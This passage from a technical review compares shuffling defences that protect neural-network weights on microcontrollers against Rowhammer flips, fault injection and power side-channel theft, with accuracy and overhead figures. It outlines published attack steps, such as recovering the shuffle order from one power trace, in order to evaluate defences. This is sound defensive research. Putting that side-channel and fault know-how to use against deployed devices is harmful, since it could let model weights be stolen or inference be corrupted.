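Shuffling channels can also protect against Rowhammer if the device moves the weights in memory instead of only fetching them in a different order. *HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this once a second. An attacker takes dozens of seconds to prepare the memory for a chosen flip, and by then the weights would have moved, so the flip would hit a random one.

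Random flips usually do little damage, but Gongye and colleagues found that accuracy still fell sharply in some runs. They therefore added a detector that works much like Köylü and colleagues' known test image but uses 20 images. If the scores differ too much from the correct ones on average, the device reloads the model. The detector only has to catch the flips that happen to do harm. Shuffling and monitoring together reduced the number of images processed per second by 0.8 to 1.4 percent, not counting reloads.

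*DNN-Defender* (2023) moves weights by swapping rows inside the memory chip. It reports 91.71 percent accuracy on a ten-class task when an attacker flips chosen bits, compared with 10.9 percent without protection.

ObfusBFA, the defence by Yan and colleagues, shifts the weights by inserting dummy neurons and layers. Ten chosen bit flips reduced the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-50 from 75.8 to 0.1 percent, but the same attack had no effect on the protected network. The protection was weaker in some smaller networks. In ResNet-32, a targeted misclassification attack that needed only three flips still succeeded 21.4 percent of the time, down from 99.7 percent without the defence.

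Yan and colleagues report that an attacker would need about 1,600 times as many rounds to damage a protected ResNet-20 as much as an unprotected one. If each round is one flip, the 30 flips in their basic attack would become about 48,000, or roughly 2 percent of the bits in the weights. The test by Rakin and colleagues could not have shown a gap nearly that large between chosen and random flips, because it stopped at 100 random flips.

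The same comparison lists only a 6.7-fold increase for DeepShuffle, but that number comes from the DeepShuffle paper, which used a different attack. The comparison therefore does not show which defence is stronger.

### Reading the order from one power trace

Ganesan and colleagues showed that an attacker who records the chip's power use can recover the shuffled order from an ordinary Fisher–Yates program. To pick each position, the program divides a random number by the number of entries left in the list and uses the remainder, and this division is the weak point.

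Their test processor, an ARM Cortex-M0+, has no circuit for division. A short program does the job by shifting and subtracting, much like long division on paper, and both its duration and its power use depend on the numbers. The attacker can work backwards from this:

1. Count the shuffled operations in the power trace. This gives the first divisor, and each later one is smaller by one.
2. Measure how long each division takes, which rules out most random numbers.
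3. Use a classifier trained on known divisions to identify the number from the remaining differences in power use.
4. Calculate the remainders and repeat the swaps to obtain the order.

The classifier identified the numbers with 100 percent accuracy from a single trace. Ganesan and colleagues conclude that this kind of software shuffling does not protect weights from theft, because an attacker can put the recorded operations back in their normal order.

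A fault attacker has less time because they must inject the fault while the network is running. The program finishes the list before it starts the layer, so an attacker with fast enough equipment could in principle work out the order and still hit the right operation. Ganesan and colleagues analysed recorded traces and did not attempt this. Even a slow analysis could help a blind attacker by showing afterwards which operation each fault had hit.

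An attacker who can inject two faults can also aim the first at the shuffle. If this makes the processor skip it, the operations stay in their normal order and the attacker can aim the second fault as usual. A design that relies on shuffling therefore also has to protect the shuffle against faults.

### Hiding the division

BlackJack's bins make the division unnecessary. The unit keeps the number of the next operation in a register inside the processor, away from the memory traffic that leaks most. Ganesan and colleagues checked the circuit with a tool that searches hardware designs for side channels, and the tool found none.

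The power measurements used an ordinary microcontroller loaded with shuffled orders calculated in advance, because no chip with this circuit was available. Thirty recordings were enough to recover 16 weights without shuffling, but the attack failed on shuffled runs with both 200 and 1,000 recordings. An MNIST network rebuilt from weights recovered under shuffling was 11.7 percent accurate, compared with 92.9 percent for the original.

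These tests probably used too few recordings to show how strong the shuffle is. By the rule of Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues, an attack that looks at only one of 16 slots needs about 16² = 256 times as many recordings as it would without shuffling, or about 7,680 here. Failure after 1,000 is therefore expected even if the shuffle only delays the attack.

In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič, Breier and Hou describe a software remedy in which the program still divides but first disguises the random number. Suppose ten entries remain and the random number is 27, so the correct pick is 7, the remainder when 27 is divided by ten. For this step, the program has two secret numbers, 3 and 7, whose product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by ten.

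| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the first secret and add a random multiple of ten | 27 × 3 + 4 × 10 | 121 |
| Divide by ten and keep the remainder | 121 = 12 × 10 + 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by the second secret and keep the last digit, without dividing | 1 × 7 | 7 |

An attacker who reads the division sees 121 and 1 but not the pick. The last step avoids division by building the product bit by bit and subtracting ten whenever the total gets too large.

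The researchers tested this on a small network with seven inputs. A few hundred recordings were enough to reveal a weight in the unprotected version, while 50,000 were not enough with the masked shuffle. This test is more convincing than the one with 1,000 recordings, because the same rule predicts that shuffling seven operations would multiply the number needed by only about 49. The attack still revealed the sign of the weight. The researchers suspect this happened because most of the test values were positive.

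The arithmetic does not fully hide the picks. A remainder of 0 in the visible division always means pick 0. With ten entries, a remainder of 5 always means pick 5, because 5 times any permitted secret ends in 5. The secrets also stay the same from one inference to the next, so an attacker who sees the same remainder twice at the same step knows that the pick was the same. The experiments did not cover an attacker who uses this information.

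Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson (2023) also broke a combination of masking and shuffling in cryptography. In *A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber*, they trained neural networks on power measurements to recover the keys of Saber, a method for agreeing on secret keys.

### Why resistance to theft is not resistance to faults

Shuffling protects a neural network better against theft than against fault injection. Shuffling 16 multiplications can make theft take up to 256 times as long, but an attacker who needs to fault a particular one of them will succeed once in 16 tries on average.

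Even the estimates for theft differ enormously. Brosch, Probst and Sigl (2022) estimated in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* that a thief would need about 47 million recordings of a small shuffled network, according to *Make Shuffling Great Again*. That would take 13 hours at 1,000 recordings a second, the speed Ganesan and colleagues assume. They estimate 4 × 10⁷⁸ years for a single neuron with 64 weights.

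Shuffling that prevents model theft may have almost no effect on the timing of a fault attack. The power traces in *Make Shuffling Great Again* clearly show the start and end of every neuron and every multiplication, with or without shuffling. The method shuffles only the multiplications within a neuron, so the neurons and their activation functions still run in the normal order. This shuffling would not hinder the laser attack on ReLU in *DeepLaser*.

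Some protection against side channels could make faults easier to time. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, found that random delays did not stop an attacker from using timing to tell activation functions apart. They propose code in which each of five functions takes exactly 108 clock cycles, whatever its input. This removes the timing leak but also makes the start of the next operation more predictable.

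Chips that do many calculations at once present a similar conflict. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the power signal of one calculating unit almost disappeared among the others when more than 16 worked in parallel. Parallelism makes theft harder, but it leaves fewer steps to shuffle. A chip with 16 units computes a layer of 128 neurons in eight batches, so a voltage glitch that disturbs all the units would reach a chosen neuron one time in eight, instead of one time in 128 on a chip that computes one neuron at a time.

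The paper explicitly excludes fault injection from its threat model. *PermuteV* (2025) describes a processor that shuffles loops in hardware, much as BlackJack does, and reports security tests against electromagnetic side channels but not against faults.

### What shuffling costs

Ganesan and colleagues simulated seven programs on the Cortex-M0+ to compare software shuffling with BlackJack. Six were neural networks and one was a simpler classifier.

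| Program | Extra time with software shuffling | Extra time with BlackJack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, dense layers | 75.8% | 1.15% |
| Spoken keywords, dense layers | 59.1% | 1.12% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 39.9% | 0.19% |
| Physical activity, convolutional | 271.4% | 0.21% |
| Gestures, convolutional | 100.1% | 0.14% |
| Heart signals, dense layers | 75.1% | 1.17% |
| Epileptic seizures, support vector machine | 86.7% | 0.58% |

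Software shuffling added 101 percent to the running time on average, about doubling it. The paper gives BlackJack's average overhead as 0.56 percent, although the seven figures average 0.65 percent. This discrepancy hardly affects the comparison because the difference between the two methods is so large.

Shuffling adds relatively little overhead to convolutional layers because they do many multiplications for each random pick. The network for physical activity has the most overhead because its convolutional layer feeds a dense layer in which every neuron has 5,632 inputs.

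Brosch and colleagues had reported low overhead for software shuffling. Ganesan and colleagues put that overhead at 18 percent and attribute the difference to the size of the test network, which had layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons. A neuron with 15 inputs needs 14 random picks, and its activation function and other fixed work take much of its time. A neuron with 5,632 inputs needs 5,631 picks but has only one activation function, so shuffling takes a larger share of its time.

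The processor may also explain part of the difference. Brosch and colleagues used a Cortex-M4, which can divide with a single instruction, while the Cortex-M0+ must run a division routine for each pick.

On a Cortex-M4, the masked shuffle in *Make Shuffling Great Again* added only 4 to 10 percent to the running time of an unprotected network, even in layers with hundreds of neurons. Because it uses the same shuffled list for every neuron in a layer, a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each needs 99 random picks instead of 9,900. Masking makes the shuffle several times slower, but compared with an ordinary shuffle, it adds only 4 percent to the running time of a layer this size and 0.49 percent to that of a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each.

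The shared list gives weaker protection against attacks that need the same slot in several neurons. The method also needs memory for two secret numbers per entry in the longest list, which can be a burden on a small microcontroller.

BlackJack can generate a new order for every neuron with little overhead. Including its random number generator, it would increase the chip's area by 2.46 percent and its power use by 3.28 percent. Ganesan and colleagues estimated these figures from a circuit design and did not manufacture the chip. A company could add software shuffling to devices already in use, but BlackJack requires new chips.
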